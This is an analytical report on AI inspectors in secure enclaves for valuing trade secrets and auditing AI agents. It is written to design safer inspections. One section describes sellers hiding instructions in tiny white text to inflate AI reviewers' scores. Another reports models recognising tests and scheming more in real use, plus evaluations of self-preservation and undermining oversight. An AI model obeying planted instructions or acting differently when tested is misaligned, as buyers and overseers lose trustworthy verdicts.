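The small firm has to weigh a less accurate verdict against a lower chance of a leak. Suppose again that one algorithm in ten is worth $4 million to the large firm and the rest are worthless. The small firm has a good algorithm and could earn $1.5 million by using it alone. After a "yes" verdict, the firms agree on a price halfway between $1.5 million and the most the large firm would pay.

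| Inspector | "Yes" to good algorithms | "Yes" to bad algorithms | Most the large firm would pay after a "yes" | Small firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hosted model | 90% | 5% | $2.67 million | $525,000 |
| Slightly weaker open-weight model | 88% | 6% | $2.48 million | $431,000 |
| Much weaker open-weight model | 80% | 10% | $1.88 million | $153,000 |

These error rates are invented, but they show how quickly mistakes reduce the price. Choosing the slightly weaker model costs the small firm about $94,000. If a leak would cost the firm $1.5 million, the enclave has to reduce the chance of a leak by more than 6 percentage points to make up for that loss. With the much weaker model, the reduction would have to be about 25 points.

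A single session with a reputable provider under a no-retention contract probably carries much less than a 6 percent chance of a leak. The enclave also carries some risk, from the hardware attacks. For a secret like this one, the small firm would therefore do better with the hosted model if that model is clearly more accurate.

The answer changes when a leak would cost far more than the deal could bring in. If the small firm's whole business depends on the same method and a leak would cost $30 million, lowering the risk by about 0.3 points would justify using the slightly weaker model. The disclosing party should also insist on an open-weight model if the provider could use the secret itself, or if the provider's safety systems are likely to flag and store the material. The large firm may agree more readily than expected, since it also benefits from being able to verify which model produced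 the verdict.

The firms can recover some of the lost accuracy by using a hosted model before the secret arrives. The hosted model could write the tests and a list of known tricks from a general description of the task, and the open-weight model would then use both inside the enclave. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a related method, Minions, in which a small model on the user's computer works with a stronger one in the cloud. Minions cut cloud-model costs by a factor of 5 to 30 with little or no loss of quality.

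Minions lets the two models exchange messages while the small one reads the private data. This would be risky for an inspection, because every question to the hosted model is an output and could contain part of the code. Letting information flow only into the enclave is safer, but the hosted model then can't respond to anything surprising in the code.

### What would make the choice unnecessary

The firms wouldn't have to choose if a provider let its closed model run in an enclave they had both checked. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* presents enclaves as a way to protect both a provider's weights and a customer's data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention installing a closed model on a customer's premises without revealing the model.

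The obstacle is that the provider would take the risk. Whoever owned the machine could try to steal the model's weights, and a leading model's weights are worth far more than a compression algorithm. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that calls for models with dangerous capabilities to run in enclaves protected against physical attacks, a protection Intel and AMD don't promise.

The provider would therefore probably keep the weights in its own data centre. The small firm might still accept this if outsiders could read all the software, an independent keyserver had to approve it, and any safety monitoring took place inside the enclave. The monitor's alerts would count as output, but an alert limited to one of eight categories and four severity levels carries only 5 bits. Frequent software updates would also cause less trouble than in a general chat service, because the provider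 would only have to keep one version unchanged until the inspection ended.

A provider may also be limited by its chips. If it uses several kinds, it might be able to offer sealed inspections on only some of them. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (Jang) reports, from a workshop in October 2025, that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing.

Open-weight models could also make the choice unnecessary if they were as accurate as closed models at the particular inspection, even if they remained less capable in general. A marketplace could test this by giving both kinds of model the same set of algorithms, some good and some rigged, and comparing their error rates. If the rates were about the same, there would be no reason to send the code to a provider.

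## Whether a language model can judge what code or an invention is worth

The choice between a hosted and an open-weight inspector depends on how accurate the inspector has to be. Stephenson and colleagues argue that an inspector can make large mistakes and still be useful, because two simple rules limit the effect of its errors, "preserving most gains from trade even with high error rates". The seller's agent rejects any offer that is too low, and the buyer's agent has a capped budget.

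### How much error the scheme can absorb

In their model, an invention's value ω is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the right price is θω. The buyer's agent misses this price by a random amount, equally likely to be anywhere from −E to +E. If it offers too little, the seller's agent rejects the offer and there is no sale. If it offers too much, the buyer overpays.

Half of all errors are overpayments, and these average E/2. The buyer's share of an average invention is (1 − θ)/2. Without a cap, his expected gain is therefore

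½ × ((1 − θ)/2 − E/2) = (1 − θ − E)/4.

The cap is θ, the right price for the most valuable invention. If the agent overpays by e, the cap saves the buyer e²/(2θ) on average across all inventions. Averaging this over all possible errors, including the half that prevent a sale, gives E²/(12θ). As long as E is no larger than θ, the expected gain with a cap is

(1 − θ − E)/4 + E²/(12θ).

The paper has a chart for θ = 0.6 but doesn't print these formulas, which give the same break-even points as the chart. The gain reaches zero at E = 0.4 without the cap, because (1 − 0.6 − 0.4)/4 = 0, and at E = 0.6 with it, because (1 − 0.6 − 0.6)/4 + 0.36/7.2 = −0.05 + 0.05 = 0.

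| Largest error, E | Buyer's gain without a cap | Buyer's gain with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Almost zero | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.056 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 0.6 | −0.05 | 0 |

A buyer could break even with an agent that can be wrong by 0.6, which is a very large error because 0.6 is the right price for the best invention in the model. But even a tiny error halves the buyer's gain, because half of all offers are then slightly too low and the seller's agent rejects them. The buyer overpays in every sale that does go through. An error of any size also halves the joint gain of the buyer and seller.

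### Overpaying on purpose

The buyer can save some of these sales by telling his agent to add a fixed amount, d, to every offer. Stephenson and colleagues find that, at the widest error range they allow (E = 2θ), adding a small d helps only if θ is below one half. Their bargaining formula always puts θ above one half, so a small d would never help at that error range.

It does help when errors are smaller. Ignoring the cap, and with a buffer no larger than E, a sale goes through with probability (E + d)/(2E), and the buyer then overpays by (E + d)/2 on average. His expected gain is

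(E + d)(1 − θ − E − d)/(4E).

The buyer's expected gain increases with the buffer d as long as E + d is below (1 − θ)/2. A small buffer is therefore worthwhile whenever E is below (1 − θ)/2, which is 0.2 if θ = 0.6. If E is 0.05, the best buffer is also 0.05. Every sale then goes through, and the buyer's expected gain rises from 0.0875 without a buffer to 0.15.

The claim that most gains survive is therefore right if errors are small and the buyer will pay a little extra. The seller's agent could achieve much the same by accepting offers slightly below the target, which would still leave the seller better off than no deal.

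### Worthless inventions and sellers who exaggerate

The scheme's tolerance for error also depends on the assumption that inventions are worth 0.5 on average. Suppose instead that nine in ten are worthless and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller of a worthless invention accepts any offer, so the buyer loses E/4 on average each time he meets one. His expected gain without a cap becomes

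0.1 × (1 − θ − E)/4 − 0.9 × E/4 = (0.1 × (1 − θ) − E)/4.

With θ = 0.6, this reaches zero at E = 0.04, a tenth of the earlier figure. The cap hardly helps, because the buyer has to set it high enough to pay for the best invention, which is far more than a small overpayment for a worthless one.

Stephenson and colleagues also assume that errors are random and unrelated to the invention's complexity. They concede that if errors grow with complexity, the lost gains could be substantial. They say a buyer can correct for a steady bias by telling his agent to offer less. But if some sellers exaggerate more than others, this correction underpays the honest ones.

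A skilled seller might always push the error to its maximum, +E. Every sale would then go through. With the cap, the buyer would break even at about E = 0.25 instead of 0.6.

### Forecasting which ventures will succeed

A fair test of a model's judgement needs outcomes that can't have been in its training data. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models on 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders and predicted which would raise more.

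The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79 percent of pairs correctly. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A combined ranking from 346 managers reached 0.19, and three investors with MBA training scored between 0.04 and 0.45.

We can compare this very roughly with the NDAI error model. With θ = 0.6, an agent as accurate as Gemini would have an E of about 0.27. With the cap, the buyer would gain about 0.04 per invention, a fifth of what he would gain with a perfect agent. He would lose slightly if sellers always pushed the error upward.

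The test was also easier than a real inspection because GPT-5 had first rewritten every campaign as a 500-word summary in a standard format, which removed much of the sales pitch. The models predicted how much money a project would attract, but a product can attract backers without working well.

Using several models may not reduce the errors much. The rankings from most versions of GPT-5 correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97, so these models mostly made the same mistakes. Csaszar and colleagues found that combining forecasts from several models didn't beat the best single model.

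*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on predicting which start-up founders would succeed. Founders picked at random would succeed 1.9 percent of the time. Leading investment firms' picks succeeded 2.9 times as often, and DeepSeek-V3's more than six times as often, or somewhat over 11 percent of the time. That rate could be very useful to an investor who backs a hundred companies, but a buyer relying on it to judge one secret would still have a nearly nine in ten chance of being wrong.

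### Predicting which research ideas will work

A buyer who is offered an untested method has to predict the result of an experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied this task by giving models two ideas from AI research and asking which would perform better on a set of tests. An inspector could compare the seller's method with the buyer's current one in the same way.

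After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with the ability to search older papers, GPT-4.1 was right on 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs. Without this training, it scored about 52 percent, and other leading models of the time did little better.

On a harder set of 45 pairs, the trained system got 29 right, and the majority vote of five expert researchers got 22 right. This suggests that a buyer wouldn't do much better by hiring people to judge an untested idea. The system also judged 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the test closest to selling a secret, and got 21 right. That result is encouraging but weak, because someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 8 percent of the time.

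Models also seem to judge well mainly in fields where they have seen many similar results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small open-weight model on ideas from language processing. It judged 77.1 percent of pairs of ideas in that field correctly, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, their best model fell to 49 percent and GPT-5 to 46 percent.

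These percentages are less bad than they look, because both teams counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders. Random guessing would score 25 percent if the model guessed afresh for each order, but 50 percent if it guessed once per pair and kept the same choice.

The small model's result shows that parties using an enclave could train an open-weight inspector to outperform a leading hosted model on a narrow task, if they had thousands of past examples from the same field.

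A convincing explanation doesn't show that the model judged well. One of Mule and colleagues' models learned to justify its choices by saying that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions had no dates.

### Valuing papers and patents

To test whether a model can judge what a single paper or patent is worth, researchers need some record of what it turned out to be worth. In *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026) asked three models to score 107,615 biotechnology papers published between 1980 and 2015, then compared the scores with the number of later patents that cited each paper.

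Papers that GPT-5-mini placed in its top band were 10.6 times as likely as a random paper to be among the most cited. But for individual papers, the correlation between its ratings and citations was only 0.49 in pharmacology, one of the best fields, and was negative in some journals. By the same rough conversion as before, an agent with a correlation of 0.49 would gain the buyer almost nothing.

These figures may also be too favourable. The models' training data presumably covered the most successful of these discoveries, and the researchers gave the models the authors, institutions and funders as well as the abstract. An inspector reading an anonymous secret would have neither advantage.

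In *ERA-IT*, Yoo, Kim and Liu (2025) measured value differently, using patent renewals. A patent's owner has to keep paying fees to renew it, so a long renewal history suggests that the owner thought it was worth the money. The researchers trained a language model on renewal histories and tested it on 10,000 European patents, where it was 11.5 percent more accurate than Longformer, an older model for long documents. But renewal shows what a patent was worth to its owner, and a secret may be worth much more or much less to a particular buyer. Secrets also have no renewal records to train on.

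### What an inspector can measure in code

An inspector can avoid most of this guesswork if it can run the secret, as it can with the compression algorithm. It can then calculate the value from a measurement and the large firm's own accounts. If the firm expects to spend $27 million storing its log files, shrinking them by 15 percent saves it about $4 million. An error of one percentage point in the measurement changes the estimate by $270,000, which is small by the standards of the NDAI model.

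Skill at coding may not help a model much when it has to judge what something is worth. Csaszar and colleagues compared 19 models' forecasts with their scores on standard tests. Scores on a coding test explained 9 percent of the variation in forecasting accuracy, while scores on a test of expert-level questions explained 32 percent. The sample is small, but it suggests that a marketplace shouldn't choose a model to value inventions by how well it programs.

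Finding faults in code is harder than measuring what the code does. If the algorithm damages one file in a thousand at random, the inspector would need to test about 3,000 files to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. If the small firm had planted the fault, testing could miss it altogether. A fault triggered only by a particular eight-byte sequence in a file would turn up by chance about once in 18 quintillion positions of random data.

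Someone therefore has to read the code, and the evidence on papers, patents and start-ups doesn't show how well a model would do this. In those tests, the models made forecasts from descriptions and didn't have to find a fault that a programmer had tried to hide. Gemini 1.5 Flash often failed to check the colouring of a network in Shumailov and colleagues' test, which is a reason for caution, though that model is now old.

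The large firm can rely less on the inspector by checking each file as it compresses it. It can immediately decompress the file, compare the result with the original, and keep the original if they differ. This would catch nearly all accidental damage, though not a program designed to start failing after a certain date.

### Sellers who write for the inspector

A seller also chooses what the inspector reads, so he can leave out bad results even if every result he submits is true. If a useless method has a 5 percent chance of doing well on any one test, a seller who runs ten tests has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one good result. The buyer should therefore supply the test data, as the large firm does with its log files. The inspector should also ask for a full list of the tests, though it can't be sure the list is complete.

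Wording probably affects the models' judgments too. Tao and colleagues found several sources whose papers got high scores but had almost no patent citations, and suggested that the models may have mistaken technical vocabulary and talk of applications for real potential. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the weaker idea did little to fool Wen and colleagues' system. But the system was right about 81 percent of the time when the better idea was more specialised, and 62 percent of the time when it was not. A seller might therefore gain by making a weak idea sound specialised.

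A dishonest seller can also hide instructions to the inspector in the material it inspects. In 2025, reports emerged that some researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which some commentators justified as self-defence. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes how to do this with text in a tiny white font, which people can't see but a model reads like any other text. Csaszar and colleagues used invisible text to catch participants who pasted the project descriptions into a chatbot.

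The measured effect of these hidden instructions varies widely. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports a test on 1,441 papers in which a hidden request for a positive review raised the average score by only about 0.35, to 7.21. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that hidden prompts can raise scores from 5.34 to 7.99. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reports that very simple instructions could get up to 100 percent of papers accepted.

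Keuper also found that many models recommended accepting more than 95 percent of papers without any hidden instruction. This leniency may be the more serious problem. If an inspector approves 95 percent of what it sees, its verdict carries at most 0.29 bits of information, so a buyer learns very little from it. The models tested in *Beyond Imitation* likewise gave rejected papers scores above the borderline for acceptance, though those papers may have been improved after the rejection.

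In the compression example, the large firm would pay up to $2.67 million after a "yes" from an inspector that passes 5 percent of bad algorithms. If hidden instructions got 20 percent of them past the inspector, the large firm would pay at most $1.33 million, less than the small firm could earn alone. The small firm would therefore leave the market, even though its algorithm was good and contained no hidden instructions. It would leave once more than one in six bad algorithms got a "yes".

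### Defences against hidden instructions

Hidden text is fairly easy to remove. The enclave can turn a document into an image and read back only what a person could see. For code, it can delete the comments and give every variable a neutral name before the inspector reads it. These steps don't stop a seller who puts the same message in plain view, for example in the text the program prints.

The instructions given to the inspector also matter. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* reports that hidden prompts had no effect on a model explicitly asked for criticism. The test was informal, but asking an inspector for faults first is easy. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, scores rose with the hidden request, but the strengths and weaknesses that the model listed covered almost the same topics as without it. It therefore seems safer to base the verdict on specific findings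 than on an overall score.

The best defence is probably to let an ordinary program decide as much as possible. If the program bases its verdict on measured file sizes and an exact comparison of the restored files with the originals, no message in the code can change that verdict, provided the algorithm runs in a separate compartment where it can't alter the test. The language model can still add a "no" if it finds something suspicious, but it can't turn a failed measurement into a "yes", so a hidden message could at most suppress a warning.

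### Judging something new

A model may be worst at judging the most valuable secrets, because it has learned from published work and a truly new method resembles little of it. Tao and colleagues cite earlier research by Liang and others, which found that AI reviewers may give too little weight to novelty and too much to the amount of data and the quality of the writing. Mule and colleagues' test also suggests that models judge unfamiliar work less well, since accuracy fell outside the training field.

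An inspector may also mistake public knowledge for a secret if somebody published the same method after the model's training ended. Wen and colleagues found that summaries of whole papers helped even with prediction. On a sample of 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 got 42 percent right by itself, 53 percent with the summaries and 39 percent with only abstracts.

Searching the web from inside an enclave could reveal the secret through the search terms. The search company might learn everything that matters from a query about combining two particular techniques to compress log files. The firms can avoid this by loading a collection of public papers, patents and code into the enclave before the inspection. A few million papers take up only a few hundred gigabytes as plain text.

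With such a collection, the inspector can report that it found no match, but it can't show that the method is new, because the collection will have gaps and competitors may use the same method in secret. A second test is to ask several models to solve the problem before any of them has seen the secret. If one proposes the same method, the large firm could probably have got it with a few queries.

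### Which verdicts to rely on

| Verdict | Whether to rely on it now |
|---|---|
| The program shrinks these files by at least 15 percent and restores them exactly | Yes, if the buyer chose the files and an ordinary program did the measuring |
| The secret is worth a certain amount to this buyer | Yes, if the amount follows from a measurement and the buyer's own costs |
| The method doesn't appear in this collection of public work | Mostly, but it may still be public elsewhere |
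| The code contains no hidden faults or tricks | Only as a reason to look further, since a "no" is more informative than a "yes" |
| This untested idea is more promising than that one | For deciding which to test first, in a field where the model has a good record |
| This process, which exists only on paper, will work and is worth a certain amount | No |

For the last two kinds of verdict, the parties could use the inspector to decide whether an experiment is worth paying for, and make most of the price depend on the experiment's result. The inspector's mistakes would then cost the buyer the price of an experiment instead of the full price.

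A marketplace could run a contest to test whether the doubtful verdicts deserve more trust. It would collect unpublished programs, plant serious faults in some of them and pay programmers a prize for each bad one that gets a "yes". The programmers should be able to practise on a copy of the inspector, as real sellers could with an open-weight model. If the inspector rejected all of 60 independently prepared bad programs, the marketplace could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in twenty such programs would pass. It would also have to include good programs, because an inspector that always answers "no" would reject every bad one.

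Inventions need a slower test. The inspector would price several hundred untested ideas, and the organisers would then pay for experiments on a random sample of them. The sample would have to include some ideas that the inspector had rated worthless, because otherwise nobody would learn how many good ones it had rejected.

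## When the secret is a trained model or an agent's program

The inspector can read and run the small firm's compression code, but it can't read a trained model's weights in the same way, so it has to give the model tasks and observe the results. It can also record the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer and look for patterns that tend to accompany a particular behaviour.

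The party relying on the verdict may be an AI system. Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent has to tell a supplier's AI sales agent what the manufacturer plans to build next year. The supplier also sells to the manufacturer's competitors, so the manufacturer wants evidence that the sales agent won't pass one customer's plans to another. But the supplier won't show anyone the sales agent's weights or program.

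The tests must also stay secret, because a supplier that saw them first could train its agent to pass them, deliberately or by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of roughly half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that an evaluator's independence and results are hard to trust if the evaluator has no privacy.

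### Tying a test result to a deployed model

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed an inspection whose result stays attached to the model. For the sales agent, it would work as follows.

1. The two companies agree on a testing program and a pass mark. The manufacturer, or an auditor it trusts, writes 500 conversations in which one customer tries to learn another's plans.
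2. Both companies check the enclave's attestation, as in the compression example. The supplier then sends in its encrypted model, and the manufacturer sends in its encrypted test conversations.
3. The program runs the tests in a separate compartment, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with anything else, and computes a score.
4. The program takes fingerprints of the model and the tests. The hardware signs them together with the score, and the signed record goes into a public log.
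5. The enclave shuts down, which erases the model and the tests.

The supplier then runs its sales agent in a second enclave. The program there fetches the signed record, computes the fingerprint of the model the supplier has loaded, and shuts down if the fingerprint doesn't match the record. The purchasing agent can check the second enclave's attestation before it sends any plans. Each reply it receives has a signature linking the reply to the model and its score. These checks are ordinary calculations, so they don't depend on the purchasing agent's judgement.

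The hardware has to sign the score as well as the fingerprints. Schnabl and colleagues say the signed record includes both, but their printed pseudocode leaves the score out. Anyone who copied the pseudocode exactly would let a supplier put a false score next to a genuine signature.

### When the model changes

Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a supplier that retrains its agent to fix an unrelated fault needs a new inspection. Compressing a model, which developers often do to make it cheaper to run, also changes the fingerprint because it stores each weight less precisely.

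Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave compress the model and sign a statement that the smaller model came from the larger one. The supplier could then test the smaller model and deploy the larger one. However, the statement shows only the smaller model's origin, and the two may behave differently. In their prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4 percent of the questions on a knowledge test correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9 percent, although the two also differed in how much text they could take in. The manufacturer should insist on a test of the version that the supplier will deploy.

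The fingerprint also has to cover more than the weights, because the same model can act very differently with new instructions or tools. Microsoft's confidential AI service publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its standing instructions and the software that runs it, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt immediately if a model tried to alter its own weights or test environment, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But they also say that the hardware takes fingerprints as the software loads, so the program would have to keep checking afterwards to detect a later change.

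### Trials in enclaves

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds of computing. Neither organisation risked a real secret, because they used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's tests. The researcher running the test could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

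Schnabl and colleagues' prototype used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and 500 prompts from each of three public tests. It ran on ordinary processors because the Amazon enclaves they chose couldn't use graphics processors. The costs below are per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
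| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

An audit in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as one on a graphics processor. The paper gives a figure of 21.7, but that is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the prototype's speed, an AI inspector would take 15 hours to write 100,000 tokens of questions and notes, and about eight minutes on the graphics processor. Enclaves with graphics processors should remove most of this difference.

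In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, into an enclave with an Nvidia graphics processor. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The prompts came from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

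This shows that a large developer will put a closed model into such a system. But AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves, so the trial had no AI inspector and no one-word verdict. The technical report gives no scores, and its slowdown figure of less than 5 percent comes from an earlier Nvidia publication. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

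Code review is difficult because each side may want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues propose that a party black out the sensitive parts, while software checks that these parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Google would have had to rewrite too much of Gemini's software to do this fully, so some code went unchecked, which AVERI knew and accepted. Even a full check would only prevent leaks, but a hidden function could still replace a harmful answer with a harmless one during the test, which is another reason for the fingerprint to cover all the code.

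Google also owned the cloud and helped verify the attestation. In their security argument, Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude against the user, but here the cloud provider was the company AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. Google would have had little to gain from stealing them. A government with secret tests for dangerous capabilities should still prefer a neutral data centre.

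### Testing a rival's model without an enclave

Anthropic and OpenAI had already tested each other's models in 2025 without any of this. Each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's publicly released models (OpenAI, 2025). In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight, with some external safeguards switched off. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as its own models or better, but saw more worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*).

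The public learned more about how models behave from the exchange than it has so far from the enclave trials. But each company could have seen the other's tests, as with any hosted model. Outsiders also had no fingerprint for checking that the tested models were the ones customers used. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the companies published their results, which didn't cover it.

Ordinary access is probably good enough for a released model and tests that nobody needs to reuse. An enclave is more useful if the model is unreleased, the tests must stay secret, or the evaluator needs to examine the model's internal activity without receiving a copy of the weights.

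### What the tests can miss

If the sales agent reveals nothing in 500 test conversations, the manufacturer can be 95 percent confident that it would fail in fewer than about 0.6 percent of similar conversations. That figure doesn't apply to a customer who tries a trick the tests didn't include.

The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest closed model from each developer did best.

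Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. But in one episode, a model suspected a test, considered refusing and still carried out the instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found that recognising a test had little effect on behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

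More tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give the example of a model that schemes in 5 percent of tests, below a limit of 10 percent. If recognising tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes 25 percent of the time in real use. To detect this, an inspector has to give the model the same tasks once in a setting that looks like a test and once in a setting that looks like ordinary work, and compare the results.

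An enclave could make this harder, since suddenly having no internet connection gives an agent a strong hint that something is unusual. But the manufacturer can safely load real conversations from its own records, which should look less like a test. An inspector with access to the weights can also adjust the model's internal activity directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then used this kind of adjustment to make it behave in a test as it did with real users.

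The sales agent probably also uses outside services, such as a price database or a hosted model, and the inspector can't see how they work. The provider of a hosted model could replace it the day after the inspection without changing the fingerprint of the agent's program. The supplier could instead run the model inside the enclave and block every connection that isn't on an agreed list. The agent's memory needs similar limits, because it changes with every conversation.

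### An AI inspector or a fixed script

Unlike a fixed script, which sends the same questions every time, an AI inspector can follow up on what it finds. Suppose the sales agent tells a customer that a certain part will be out of stock in March. A script that searches the answers for other customers' names would find nothing wrong. An inspector might try to find out where the information came from, ask about other months and discover that the agent will reveal a competitor's whole production schedule to anyone who asks about stock.

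The disadvantage is that the next inspection may go differently. Two suppliers' agents would face different questions, so the manufacturer couldn't easily compare their results. A supplier could also keep trying until it passed. If an inspector finds a certain flaw 70 percent of the time, a supplier with three attempts has about a 66 percent chance of passing at least once. A public log of failures wouldn't prevent this, because the supplier could change one unimportant weight and return with a new fingerprint, so the limit on attempts has to apply to the supplier rather than to each fingerprint.

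As with code, the inspector should probably look for problems and leave the verdict to an ordinary program, which would run a fixed test several times for each problem. If the enclave kept the tests encrypted, an arbitrator could repeat them later.

### What "passes these tests" lets a counterpart rely on

If every check succeeds and the hardware is secure, the purchasing agent has confirmed that the sales agent it is dealing with has the same weights, instructions and code as the one that passed. A published test score can't establish this, because the supplier could still use a different model.

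How far the result applies outside the test depends on the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that if a model does something in a test, it can do it, whether or not it recognised the test. Tests give weaker support to claims about how often a model does something. A claim that bad behaviour stays below some limit may be false even though the test supports it, because a model might hold back during a test. Answering the manufacturer's question about leaks requires a claim of this last kind.

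The programs in Tennenholtz's game could read each other's code to determine what the other would do, but the purchasing agent can rely only on a probability. Suppose competitors make ten attempts a year to get the manufacturer's plans, and a leak would cost the manufacturer $1 million. If the sales agent fails 0.6 percent of the time, the chance of a leak is about 6 percent a year, and the expected loss is nearly $60,000. The expected loss could be much higher if the sales agent behaves worse outside the test. The manufacturer might let its agent share next month's order but not the plans for the whole year.

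## How AI agents bargain, and whether they disclose

An inspection can show that a secret works, but the two sides still have to agree on a price. In the compression example, the algorithm is worth $4 million to the large firm and $1.5 million to the small firm on its own, so any price in between leaves both better off. The bargaining rules determine the price within this range, and sometimes whether the firms make a deal.

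### Four ways to set a price

Suppose for now that both agents know both figures. Under the simplest rule, the firms agree on a split beforehand and an ordinary program calculates it. The even split in the NDAI model gives $2.75 million.

The agents could instead take turns making offers until one of them accepts. The economist Ariel Rubinstein solved this game in 1982 for players who lose by waiting. Suppose each extra round shrinks the $2.5 million gain by a tenth. An agent that rejects an offer makes the next one, so it will accept no less than 90 percent of what a proposer can get. If the proposer's share is x, then 1 − x = 0.9x, and x is about 0.53. The agents agree on the first offer, at a price of $2.82 million if the small firm's agent goes first and $2.68 million if the large firm's does.

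With a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, one agent names a price and the other accepts or exits. The small firm's agent would ask for just under $4 million if it made the offer, and the large firm's agent would offer just over $1.5 million.

Finally, each firm could give the enclave one sealed number: the most the buyer will pay, or the least the seller will take. If the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Honest numbers would again give $2.75 million, but firms that know each other's true limits have no reason to be honest. If both submit $2 million, neither can gain by changing its number, and this holds for any other price between their true limits.

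### What the enclave doesn't reveal

The enclave shows the algorithm to the large firm's agent, but it doesn't show the small firm's agent how much the algorithm is worth to the large firm. That value depends on how much data the large firm plans to store and how soon it will replace its current system. The small firm's outside option depends on its own product plans, which the large firm can't see either.

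Suppose each firm knows only its own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $6 million. If the small firm makes a single offer at price p (in millions), the large firm accepts with probability (6 − p)/6, and the small firm then gains p − 1.5. The small firm's expected gain is the product of these, which is largest at p = 3.75. The large firm accepts because it values the algorithm at $4 million. If it had valued the algorithm at $3 million, it would have refused, and the firms would have missed a joint gain of $1.5 million.

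When the firms submit sealed limits, both exaggerate. In the standard equilibrium for these numbers, the large firm submits two thirds of its value plus $0.5 million, or $3.17 million. The small firm submits two thirds of its outside option plus $1.5 million, or $2.5 million. They trade at $2.83 million. The limits overlap only if the algorithm is worth at least $1.5 million more to the large firm than to the small one, so the firms miss every sale with a smaller gain.

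| Way of setting the price | Both agents know both figures | Each firm knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| Even split by formula | $2.75 million | $2.83 million, because the firms supply the figures themselves |
| Alternating offers, small firm first | $2.82 million | Varies, because an agent can delay to make its principal's gain look small |
| Single offer from the small firm | Just under $4 million | $3.75 million |
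| Single offer from the large firm | Just over $1.5 million | $2 million |
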